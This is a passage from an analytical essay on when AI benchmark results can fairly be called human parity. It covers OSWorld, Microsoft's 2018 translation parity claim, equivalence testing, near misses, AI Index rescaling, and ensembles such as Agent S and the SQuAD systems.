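*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced a much harder benchmark with 108 tasks. In one, the test-taker files an expense claim by finding receipts, checking bank records and responding to an email that arrives partway through. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task.

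That time is the main human figure. Two people completed each task to check that it was solvable and fairly scored, and recorded how long it took. The researchers revised flawed tasks and removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous. This was a sensible way to build the test, but it doesn't give a success rate for people seeing the tasks for the first time. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page also gives the human time but no human score.

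No one can therefore claim that a system has surpassed a measured human score on OSWorld 2.0. At its release, the best system completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's new agent had completed 41.7% of the tasks on an updated version of the benchmark and scored 77.3% with partial credit.

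A new human baseline would need more than one attempt per task. With only 108 tasks, a human score of 72% from single attempts would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. To surpass it, a system would need to lead by about 11 points in tasks fully completed, compared with six on the original OSWorld. Repeated attempts would reduce the uncertainty due to individual people, but only more tasks would reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

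### When a simple threshold is enough

One could argue that these requirements are too demanding and that the point-score rule is enough. OSWorld published its human baseline of 72.36% in April 2024, long before any system came near it, and Simular's 72.6% is higher.

This argument works well for a prize, a bet or a forecast, where people need a definite answer and have agreed on the rules, including the threshold, in advance. A forecaster who bet in 2024 that a system would score above 72.36% by the end of 2025 should win, even though the lead was tiny.

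A simple threshold is also reasonable for tracking a field that is improving quickly. On the verified list, the first score above the human baseline came in December 2025 and the first clear lead came in April 2026. A difference of about four months hardly matters to someone who wants to know roughly when AI systems caught up with the students.

The threshold is less useful for deciding whether a particular system is better than people. A company that wants an agent to take over a process done by people would learn almost nothing from a lead of 0.24 points. It should ask for a clear lead, several runs and a human score from the same version of the test.

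Whoever sets the threshold can build in much of this protection beforehand. For OSWorld, they could require an average of at least 79% over five runs, on a named version of the test and with settings chosen in advance. The result would still be easy to check, but a system would be much less likely to pass by luck. The human score would have to come from the same version, because a margin for chance can't correct for a baseline measured on a different test.

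## When do close scores show a match, and why does a near miss not count?

When a system's score is close to the human baseline, the difference is often too small to be statistically significant, but that doesn't by itself show that the system has matched people. In 2018, Microsoft concluded from such a result that its translation system had matched people, and two groups of researchers soon challenged that conclusion using the same translations.

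### Microsoft's definition of parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, asked bilingual crowd workers to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how accurately an English translation conveyed the meaning of a Chinese sentence. The best version of Microsoft's system averaged 69.0, while human translations from a commercial vendor averaged 68.5.

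Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Their system met this definition. They added that this did not mean the system was better than people or free of errors, and that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text.

The weakness of this definition is that a difference can fail to reach significance either because the translations are equally good or because the test is too small or too insensitive to show which is better. If people score 80% on a test of 100 questions, a system that scores 70% is not significantly worse. A developer could therefore make parity easier to claim by running a small test.

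Whether translations reach parity can depend on how many ratings are collected, as Microsoft's own data show. The crowd workers also rated a third set of translations, which people had produced by correcting the output of Google Translate. In the second and third rounds, with about 600 ratings per set, these corrected translations were not significantly worse than the human ones. They were significantly worse when the team pooled all three rounds. The gap in average scores was 1.2 points in the second round, 1.7 in the third and 1.2 in the pooled data, so the result changed because the number of ratings had tripled. The pooled result may overstate the evidence, since nearly the same workers rated the same sentences each time.

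The 69.0 and 68.5 also come from only one of four samples of sentences. On the other three, the human translations scored higher than the same version of the system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was significant alone, but their average is about as large as the gap that became significant for the corrected translations. Hassan and colleagues did not pool different samples because that could distort their adjustment for strict and lenient raters. If they had pooled them, the system might well have lost its parity too.

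### Whole articles and professional translators

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) that the crowd workers missed some errors because they saw only one sentence at a time. Microsoft's system also translated each sentence separately, whereas a human translator can consider the whole article.

Professional translators compared Microsoft's human and machine translations in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Four checked the translations against the Chinese text and judged which conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the translations and judged which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

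| What the translators judged | Chose the human translation | Chose the machine translation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | no |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | yes |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 | yes |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 | yes |

The first row is the closest to Microsoft's test and also shows no significant difference. The human translations got 46% of those votes, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 53%. That interval includes both a slight preference for the human translations and a clear preference for the machine's, so the result is not evidence that they were equally good. When the translators judged whole articles for meaning, the human share rose to 58%.

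In an article about a new app, the human translator consistently called the app "WeChat Move the Car", but the system gave it three different names in six sentences, including "Twitter Move Car". Someone who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed the inconsistency.

The result for meaning in whole articles is weaker than it looks from the vote count, because there were only 50 articles and the significance test treated four translators' votes on the same article as independent. The results for the quality of the English are stronger and do not depend entirely on showing whole articles. On this question, which Microsoft had not asked its raters, the professionals preferred the human English by 106 votes to 66 even when they saw only single sentences.

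Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which probably made these sentences easier for the system.

Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations. The evaluators worked through 49 articles in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. The table gives scores calculated from their rankings, and a higher score is better.

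| Original language and evaluators | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, everyone | 0.77 | 1.06 | no |
| Chinese, everyone | 1.94 | 1.20 | yes |
| Chinese, professionals only | 2.25 | 1.20 | yes |
| Chinese, non-professionals only | 1.32 | 0.94 | no |

The system met Microsoft's definition of parity on the Chinese articles when non-professionals judged it, but not when professionals did. The non-professionals made more comparisons, so the size of the test does not explain this difference. They also agreed with one another less often, so their judgements measured quality less precisely. However, there were only two professionals and three non-professionals, so some of the difference may be due to the particular people chosen.

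The paper's most persuasive evidence comes from Microsoft's own ratings. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the ratings for only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored about five points higher, a significant difference. The reanalysis undermines the parity claim without using different raters or showing them more context.

Toral and colleagues also found grammatical errors and mistranslations in the human translations, and suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had edited machine output. A weak human baseline makes parity easier to reach, so a better translator would probably have beaten the machine by more. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) later attributed the parity finding to weaknesses in the evaluation, and found significantly fewer errors in professional translations than in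 machine translations.

### How to test for a match

Läubli and colleagues point out that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which Microsoft's definition did not require. An equivalence test provides that evidence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two scores lies within the chosen margin on both sides of zero.

Requiring the interval to fit within the margin puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a match. A small test produces a wide interval that is unlikely to fit, so a developer can no longer benefit from collecting too little data.

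Suppose people score 80%, a system scores 78% and the margin is three points. The table shows what we could conclude from tests of different sizes if we treat the two scores as independent.

| Number of items | 95% interval for the system's score minus the human score | Significantly worse? | Difference within three points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −7.0 to 3.0 points | no | not shown |
| 5,000 | −3.6 to −0.4 points | yes | not shown |
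| 50,000 | −2.5 to −1.5 points | yes | yes |

With 500 items, the system would have reached parity under Microsoft's definition. It would not pass the equivalence test, because it could be as much as seven points worse than people. With 5,000 items, it is clearly worse.

In the last row, the system is clearly worse than the baseline, but by less than the margin, so it passes the equivalence test. We should still count it as below the baseline when judging a claim of human parity. A margin is necessary because no finite test can show that a difference is exactly zero. That justifies tolerating some uncertainty about whether the system is behind, but not ignoring a deficit we have measured. Under this rule, a larger test can overturn a match, although the earlier finding that the difference was less than three points would still be correct.

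A non-inferiority test is similar but checks only the lower end of the interval. Medical researchers use it to find out whether a cheaper or safer treatment is at most slightly less effective than the standard one. It suits parity claims well because the possibility that a system is much better than people should not count against it. For example, if people score 80% and a system scores 81% on 2,000 items, the interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points. The system passes a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin, but this result does not show that it is equivalent to people or better than them.

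These tests need more data than many benchmarks provide. If people and a system both scored exactly 80%, the benchmark would need about 1,400 items for the interval to fit within three points in either direction, and about 12,300 for it to fit within one. On OSWorld's 369 tasks, even identical scores of 72.36% would leave an uncertainty of about 6.5 points in either direction. Comparing results task by task would narrow the interval, but probably not enough to establish a close match.

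The choice of margin matters as much as the number of items. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can pick one wide enough to show a match. The margin should also depend on how many mistakes people make. A margin of three points may be reasonable when people score 80%, but when they score 98%, a system could make more than twice as many errors as people and still count as a match.

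### Why close is not enough

A near miss is a score just below the baseline. One reason not to count it as parity is that closeness has no natural cut-off. If 78% is close enough to 80%, it is hard to explain why 77% is not, and people claiming parity can set the cut-off just below their own system's score. The baseline is also uncertain and depends on who took the test, but once it is chosen, everyone can agree on whether a score is below it.

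A small difference in scores can also hide a large difference in errors. A system that scores 95% makes 2.5 times as many mistakes as people who score 98%. On 10,000 invoices, that would mean 500 errors instead of 200. The same three-point gap matters much less on a hard test. If people score 23% and a system scores 20%, the system fails only about 4% more often.

The remaining failures may also be the hardest to fix. A system might improve quickly by learning to handle common requests, then stall on unusual ones that people manage easily. Its past progress would then be a poor guide to how soon it will reach parity. Some systems have passed the baseline soon after coming close to it, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the remaining failures will be hard to fix.

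Some failures are also worse than others. Stanford HAI reports that when people misread the time on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, their median error was three minutes. For AI models, it was between one and three hours. The models scored far below people on this test, but a system with a much closer score could still make larger errors than people do.

### Scores as a percentage of the human baseline

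The main chart in Stanford HAI's AI Index makes near misses look closer to parity than they are. It sets the human baseline at 100%, so a system's 66.3% score on OSWorld appears as about 92%, even though the system failed 22% more tasks than people did.

The table applies the same calculation to three other tests covered by Stanford HAI and to the invented example of 95% against 98%. GAIA tests general assistants, and WebArena consists of tasks on realistic websites. Some of these results, including OSWorld's, are now out of date.

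| Test | Best system | People | System's score as a share of the human score | System's failures compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.1% | 56% | 5.0 times as many |
| GAIA | 74.5% | 92% | 81% | 3.2 times as many |
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.35% | 92% | 1.2 times as many |
| WebArena | 74.3% | 78.2% | 95% | 1.2 times as many |
| Invented example | 95% | 98% | 97% | 2.5 times as many |

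The hypothetical system looks closest to parity when we compare scores, but it is further behind than the OSWorld and WebArena systems when we compare failures. Measuring scores as a percentage of the human baseline also leaves little room above parity on easy tests. If people score 98%, a perfect system reaches only 102% of the baseline.

Rescaling is still useful for showing many tests on one chart, and readers can easily see whether a line has crossed 100%. The accompanying text is less clear. Stanford HAI writes that several tests "have reached or approached the human benchmark", including GPQA Diamond, the image-based test MMMU and the mathematics competition AIME. On GPQA Diamond, the best result of 93% is well above Stanford HAI's expert baseline of 81.2%. For MMMU and AIME, readers can't tell from that phrase whether systems score above or below people.

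Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) states in its opening list of main findings that models "meet or exceed" human baselines on PhD-level science, multimodal reasoning and competition mathematics. These appear to be the same three tests, but the wording no longer allows for the possibility that systems had only approached the baseline.

The treatment of SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software problems, is more confusing. In its chapter on technical performance, Stanford HAI writes that results rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. These can't be ordinary scores, because the best model in the same chapter's ranking solved 76.8% of the tasks in February 2026. Stanford HAI explains in its list of main findings that the figure is a percentage of the human baseline.

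The summary web page, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives the same finding without that explanation. The Decoder (2026) then reported that performance had jumped "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". The best model in the ranking failed nearly a quarter of the tasks, but a reader would naturally conclude from that wording that AI could solve almost all of them.

Stanford HAI's discussion of SWE-bench Verified gives no human score. If 76.8% is close to 100% of the human baseline, that baseline must be roughly 80%, but we would also need to know whose performance it represents. Nearly matching experienced programmers working on their own software is a much greater achievement than nearly matching students who have never seen the code.

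### When the test itself causes the near miss

Label errors can make a system score below people even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose people score 97% on a corrected version of a test, but systems take the original version, in which 5% of the official answers are wrong. A system that gives the true answer every time will score 95%, two points below people, even though it is more accurate than they are.

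When a benchmark's official answers contain errors, the solution is to correct them and rescore both the people and the system, as Faria and colleagues did for speech recognition. Lowering the human baseline by a few points instead would also pass systems that fell short because of their own mistakes. If people took the same faulty test and still scored 97%, the errors are a weaker excuse for a system's lower score, because the human result shows that 97% is attainable. People might have an unfair advantage only if they tended to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the official answers.

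The number of wrong answers is also easy to overestimate. Stanford HAI reports that a review found invalid-question rates from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another, GSM8K. But the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the 42% describes only those 50 questions, and the rate across all of GSM8K could be much lower.

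### From indistinguishable to ahead in four weeks

*Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes both an inconclusive result and a clear lead. The study compared 19 models with 1,667 adults who had judged whether portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. The models saw the same four practice images as the people, then judged 198 portraits one at a time. The scores give equal weight to real and AI-generated images.

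People in their 20s averaged 88.5%, and those in their 60s averaged 65.9%. The overall average was 85.2%, but more than three-quarters of participants were in their 20s or 30s, so a sample with a more typical range of ages would have scored lower.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest of 14 models, at 87.1% with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its interval runs from 5.6 points below people in their 20s to 2.8 points above them. It would fail an equivalence test with a three-point margin, so the comparison with that age group is undetermined. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the leading models as statistically indistinguishable from people in their 20s and 30s, and write in their summary that the June models "only matched" these groups.

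Further runs suggest GPT-5.5 was probably behind. When the researchers repeated the test with five other sets of practice images, its score ranged from 72.3% to 89.0% and averaged 84.4%. None of the June models reached even the average for all ages on these runs. Their best scores in the original test were probably due in part to luck, both because of which practice images were used and because the researchers were looking at the highest of 14 results.

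About four weeks later, the researchers tested five new models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% (95% interval 89.8% to 95.8%), clearly ahead of people in their 20s. It averaged 92.1% over the five other sets of practice images but scored only 84.5% on one of them.

Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, only 0.1 points above people in their 20s, but averaged 91.9% on the repeated runs. It also made different mistakes from people. In the original test it caught every AI-generated portrait but wrongly labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated, compared with 14.3% for people across all ages. A website that used the model to remove fake profiles would therefore wrongly remove more real users than a typical participant would, even though the model's overall score was higher than the human average.

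The models' July lead may be inflated, because the portraits and their labels had been public since August 2025 and developers could have included them in training data. Kim and colleagues write that this would strengthen their main conclusion, because it would raise the models' scores. That is true for the June finding that models were not ahead of young adults, but the same possibility weakens the July finding that they were. Testing the models on new portraits would show whether the lead is real.

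### Early warnings

Near misses do not establish parity, but the speed of this change is a good reason to pay attention to them. Someone who ignored the June models because they had not beaten young adults would have had about four weeks to prepare. Progress can also be fast on more dangerous tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the best result on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity challenges, rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%.

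A government or developer that needs time to prepare should set a warning level below the human baseline, such as 80% of the human score, and decide in advance what it will do when a system reaches that level. Calling this a warning level avoids describing the system as human-level before it is.

The burden of proof should also change when an ability is dangerous. A developer claiming parity has to show that its system is not worse than people, but for a dangerous ability it is safer to assume that a system may have reached human level until a test rules this out. In the earlier example with 500 items, the system scored two points below people but could have been three points better than them, so a cautious regulator would treat it as possibly human-level. With 5,000 items, the regulator could rule that out, but the next model might close the two-point gap.

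## Does an ensemble of models count as reaching human parity?

An ensemble can score above a human baseline even when every model in it scores below it. This happened on SQuAD in January 2018 and on OSWorld in December 2025, and both times the developers announced that AI had matched or beaten people. Whether such a claim is reasonable depends largely on how the ensemble produces its answer.

### Five ways to use several attempts

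| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging separately trained models | Developers train several models and take the answer with the highest total confidence | Alibaba's 2018 reading system, with 15 models |
| Voting over repeated answers | One model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer wins | Five answers to one yes-or-no question |
| Selecting an attempt | Another model compares the finished attempts and picks one | Agent S with ten attempts by GPT-5 |
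| Combining several companies' models | Models from different developers attempt the same task or do different parts of it | Agent S with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Counting any success | The task counts as solved if at least one attempt is right | GPT-6 Astra's score within four attempts on SRE-Bench |

Researchers often call the any-success score pass@N, where N is the number of attempts. It is easy to confuse with "best of N", which usually means that a selector chose one attempt without knowing the official answer.

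Counting any success is the only one of these methods that doesn't require a single final answer. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question twice, first "yes" and then "no". One answer must be right, so any system could score 100% this way, even though someone who received both answers would learn nothing from them.

A score that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds can still describe a usable system, provided the system or its user can identify a correct attempt without the official answer. For example, a computer program can check a formal mathematical proof, so a system can keep generating proofs until one passes. Astra's 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench is comparable with a human score only if Astra or its user could identify which attempt had worked.

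### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that an odd number of voters, n, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly k voters are right, for every k from (n+1)/2 to n:

chance of a correct majority = Σ [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With five voters, that means adding the chances that exactly three, four or five are right:

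10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

If each voter is right 70% of the time, the three terms are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. A single voter would be 10 percentage points below a human baseline of 80%, while the majority vote of five would be 3.7 points above it.

Voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

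The any-success score is the chance that at least one of five voters is right. If the voters are independent and each is right with probability p, the score is 1 − (1−p)⁵, which is 99.8% when p is 70% and 92.2% when p is 40%. Even five random guesses on a two-choice question would include the right answer 96.9% of the time.

### Why shared errors shrink the gain

The formula assumes that voters make mistakes independently. Models with similar designs and training data tend to fail on the same questions, and repeated answers from one model are likely to share even more mistakes. The table shows how five voters who each average 70% perform together under different assumptions about their errors.

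| How the errors are distributed | Majority vote | Any success |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter has a 70% chance on every question | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| All five fail together on 20% of questions and err independently on the rest | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Every voter has a 95% chance on two-thirds of questions and a 20% chance on the rest | 68.5% | 89.1% |
| All five always give the same answer | 70.0% | 70.0% |

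When some questions are much harder than others, voting can lower the score even when the average voter is right 70% of the time. Voting corrects the few mistakes on easy questions, but it also removes most of the lucky correct answers on hard ones.

Results on SQuAD show how much shared errors can limit the gain from an ensemble. *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yan and Wu, 2018) describes Alibaba's system, SLQA+. They trained the same model 15 times and, for each question, took the answer with the highest total confidence. This raised the exact-match score from 80.4% to 82.4%. If 15 voters were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Inconsistencies in SQuAD's official answers limit any system's score, but most of the gap between 82.4% and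 99% is probably due to the models making the same mistakes.

According to *MEMEN* (2017), almost all the top systems on SQuAD were ensembles by then, and they usually combined models that differed only in their random starting values. *MEMEN*'s own ensemble of 14 models was more varied, because it also used different settings for how much a model changed at each training step and how much of its network was randomly switched off during training.

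*Document Modeling with Graph Attention Networks for Multi-grained Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that combining human annotators raised their score from 73.4% to 87.2% for long answers and from 57.5% to 75.7% for short ones. The paper concludes that human annotators are much more diverse than models with the same structure and different random starting values.

### SQuAD in January 2018

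Microsoft announced in January 2018 that a research team had reached human parity on SQuAD. The team's system scored 82.650% for exact match, Alibaba's scored 82.440%, and people scored 82.304%. People scored 91.2% for F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the official one. Both systems were ensembles, and the table compares them with the corresponding single models.

| System | Exact match, single model | Exact match, ensemble | F1, single model | F1, ensemble |
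|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's r-net+ | 79.9% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Alibaba's SLQA+ | 80.4% | 82.4% | 87.0% | 88.6% |

Both ensembles exceeded the human score on exact match, but neither single model did. On F1, even the ensembles were more than 2.5 points below the human score.

This pattern suggests the ensembles had become good at predicting how many words the official answer would contain. They could learn the usual lengths from tens of thousands of training questions, while people often highlighted a little too much or too little. People were still ahead on F1, which is less sensitive to these small differences in length and so gives a better idea of who found the right part of the paragraph.

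The leads on exact match were also small. The hidden test contained about a tenth of SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions, so Microsoft's ensemble was ahead by about 35 questions and Alibaba's by about 14. Each score had a standard error of around 0.4 points, so neither lead was clear. The human score came from one worker per question, so the benchmark compared a group of models with individual people.

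The publicity left out much of this. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, quoted the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that Alibaba's model had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset rather than the test. Microsoft's announcement was more careful. It specified that the score was for exact match, and Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia said people were still much better at understanding the complexity and nuance of language.

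An ensemble was also the first to pass the human score on F1. On Stanford's leaderboard, Microsoft's nlnet ensemble scored 91.202% on September 9, 2018, 0.019 points below the human score. A new version passed it on September 26 with 91.677%. Nine days later, Google's BERT, a single model, scored 91.835%. *BERT* (2018) notes that this model beat the best earlier ensemble on F1, although it was slightly behind on exact match.

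### SuperGLUE in January 2021

On SuperGLUE, a single model was enough to pass the human score. Microsoft reported in January 2021 that its DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on its own and 90.3 as an ensemble, compared with 89.8 for people. VentureBeat named DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena as the first two systems to pass the human baseline.

Microsoft described the ensemble's half-point lead as "a decent margin". But the overall score is an average of eight tasks, and the single model beat people on only three of them: BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD. Its nine-point lead on MultiRC, averaged over that task's two metrics, added more than a point to its overall score. Without MultiRC, where the human score was surprisingly weak, people would have been ahead of both the single model and the ensemble.

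Using an ensemble improved the results on only three tasks, COPA, CB and WiC, and DeBERTa still scored below people on all three. About half of the overall gain came from COPA, where the score rose from 96.8% to 98.4%, or eight more correct answers out of 500. The single model's overall lead over people was smaller than this gain, and about four more wrong answers on COPA would have erased it.

DeBERTa therefore reached parity under the point-score rule whether or not we count ensembles, but in both cases its lead was within the uncertainty in the human score. Microsoft itself wrote that the model was by no means at the human level of language understanding.

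### How Agent S chooses among ten attempts

Agent S passed OSWorld's human baseline with a more elaborate method. It attempts each task ten times, starting from identical copies of the same virtual computer (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*). In the best version, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each make five of the attempts.

Ten attempts can produce hundreds of screenshots, too many for a model to compare easily. A model therefore compares the screen before and after each action and describes what changed. For mouse actions, the system marks the pointer's position and supplies an enlarged image of that area, which helps the model detect, for instance, that a click on "Save" had no effect. The result is a short account of each attempt.

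GPT-5 then judges the attempts, using all ten accounts and the first and last screenshots of each attempt. It answers a multiple-choice question about which attempt best completed the task, and OSWorld's script scores only that attempt. GPT-5 chooses without access to the official result, so the ensemble is a real system that commits to one answer.

| Version of Agent S | Attempts per task | Score |
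|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 66.0% |
| GPT-5, with selection | 10 | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with selection | 10 | 72.6% |
| People | 1 | 72.36% |

With one attempt, the agent was more than six points below people using either model. Selection accounts for the whole of its tiny lead.

The judge chose better than chance but still made many mistakes. On 159 of the 361 tasks, some of GPT-5's ten attempts succeeded and others failed, so the choice affected the result. The judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of these tasks. Based on the overall scores, choosing at random would have worked on about 62%.

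The same scores imply that all ten attempts failed on about 74 tasks, roughly a fifth of the test. If the attempts had failed independently, all ten would have failed on only about one task in 19,000. Some of the 74 are probably faulty tasks that no correct attempt could pass, but the high number also shows that the attempts shared many weaknesses.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected the judge's apparent mistakes and concluded that many of the chosen attempts were acceptable, because OSWorld's scripts often accept only one solution. Their adjusted score for ten GPT-5 attempts is 76.3%. We shouldn't compare this with the human score of 72.36%, because the students' work was not rechecked in the same way. The researchers also describe rechecking only the failures, which can raise the score but not lower it.

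How the final attempt is chosen can matter as much as the number of attempts. GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper model, averaged 49.8% with one attempt. When a judge rated each of its ten attempts separately and took the highest-rated one, the score rose only to 50.4%. Comparing accounts of the ten attempts with one another raised it to 60.2%.

Adding more models doesn't always help either. The researchers tried 11 combinations of models, each with four attempts in total. The table shows some of the results.

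| Models | Score after selection | Any of four attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |

Using all four models gave the highest any-success score but a lower selected score than using Opus alone. A wider variety of attempts made it more likely that one would succeed, but the weaker models also gave the judge more bad attempts to choose from.

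None of these combinations beat people after selection, but all of them would have if we had counted a task as solved whenever any result was successful. A developer could have used that method to claim parity for GPT-5, Opus or Gemini alone, even though a user would have received a successful result on at most 70% of tasks.

The researchers chose the final pair of models because it did best in this comparison, which used OSWorld itself. Some of the judge's instructions also seem to fit OSWorld's tasks closely, such as one to make sure the agent closes Chrome's settings tab. Both choices may have raised the score slightly. But with three attempts, the method also improved results by 6.4 points on a set of Windows tasks and 3.5 points on a set of Android tasks.

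### What ten attempts cost

One GPT-5 attempt cost an average of $0.72 per task, so ten cost $7.20. The accounts and the judging brought the total to between about $7.30 and $8.30, depending on whether the listed price of the accounts covers one attempt or all ten. The researchers don't give a price for the version with Opus.

For comparison, a person who earned $20 an hour and took five minutes per task would cost about $1.67 per task. Under those assumptions, ten GPT-5 attempts with selection cost more than four times as much as a person. One attempt costs less than half as much as a person but scored about ten points lower.

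Splitting a budget among several attempts helps only if the budget is large enough. When there were few steps in total, a single agent did best because several agents sharing them would each have run out before finishing. Four attempts sharing 200 steps scored about four points higher than a single agent, and ten attempts sharing 1,000 steps scored about six points higher.

### Counting any system that gives one answer

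One position is that an ensemble counts if it commits to one answer per task without access to the official result, regardless of how it produced the answer. A company that wants to process invoices cares whether the finished work is correct, not how many models took part.

This rule excludes scores that count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it allows the SQuAD ensembles, Agent S and both versions of DeBERTa. It also fits the definition of parity, which doesn't require the system to be a single model.

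The main difficulty is that some ensembles depend on conditions that exist in a test but not in ordinary work. Agent S needs several identical copies of the computer, so that a failed attempt does no harm. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts on a user's live desktop could interfere with one another, and that separate virtual computers don't solve the problem when a task involves a shared email account or shopping cart. For example, if ten attempts each send an email, all ten emails go out even though only one attempt is selected.

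Agent S's result therefore supports a claim of human parity only on tasks that a system can attempt several times on separate copies before keeping one result. These include a lot of office work, such as editing a spreadsheet, but not everything people do on a computer. Reading tests like SQuAD don't raise this problem, because answering a question 15 times has no side effects.

### Counting only single models

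Another position is that only a single model should count, which makes sense if the claim is about what one model can do. Agent S's 72.6%, for example, doesn't show that either GPT-5 or Opus had matched people on its own.

Credit can be especially hard to assign when the selector is much stronger than the models making the attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which averaged 33.3% on OSWorld. With ten attempts, it reached 40.9% when it wrote and judged the accounts, but 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. More than half of the improvement from 33.3% to 51.5% depended on GPT-5, which had not attempted any of the tasks.

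However, a general rule that only single models can reach parity has two problems. It would exclude a working system that had reached the human score just because the system has several parts. It is also hard to enforce, because a company can generate several answers internally and show customers only one, so the system would look like a single model to outsiders.

Counting ensembles has usually changed the date of parity by only a few months. The table uses the point-score rule and takes its dates from leaderboards or developers' announcements. For OSWorld, "single" means one attempt per task.

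| Test and metric | Ensemble above people | Single model or attempt above people |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | January 2018 | by June 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | September 26, 2018 | October 5, 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | March 20, 2019 | July 20, 2019 |
| SuperGLUE, average | by January 6, 2021 | by January 6, 2021 |
| OSWorld, tasks completed | December 2025 | February 2026 |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates machines' success on SQuAD 1.1's F1 metric to September 2018, which is when the ensemble succeeded. The date for single models differs by nine days.

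Ensembles may therefore be an early sign of what single models will soon do. The eight highest-ranked systems on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard are now all single models. On OSWorld, the first system to outscore people with a single attempt was Lenovo's, at 74.5%. It used Opus 4.5, one of the two models in Agent S, so better software around the same model had removed the need for ten attempts. But five cases aren't enough to establish a rule, and all five come from periods of fast progress.

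### Counting ensembles only at comparable cost

A compromise is to accept ensembles only if they cost about as much as the alternative. Without a limit, a wealthy developer can raise its score by paying for more attempts. Terminal-Bench (2025), a test of work in a computer's text-based command line, gives a similar reason for its time limits. Its maintainers found that an apparent top entry had changed the limits, and compared this to giving one student more time in an exam.

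A time limit doesn't control how much computation or money a system uses, though, because ten attempts can run in parallel and finish almost as quickly as one. A rule meant to control either would need to limit the total directly.

It would also need to apply to single models, whose costs vary widely. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines two ways to spend more on one attempt: allowing more steps and letting the model see more of its earlier screenshots. On Yutori's copy of the OSWorld results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a 15-step limit and 62.9% with a 100-step limit. That 20-point difference, from one model making one attempt, is larger than any gain Agent S got from selection.

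The larger problem is choosing what to compare the cost with. Almost every ensemble fails if the standard is a single attempt by the same model, because running 15 models costs about 15 times as much as running one. If the standard is a person's wage, an ensemble of cheap models might pass while a single expensive model fails. A price cut could also change the result, even though the system's answers stayed the same.

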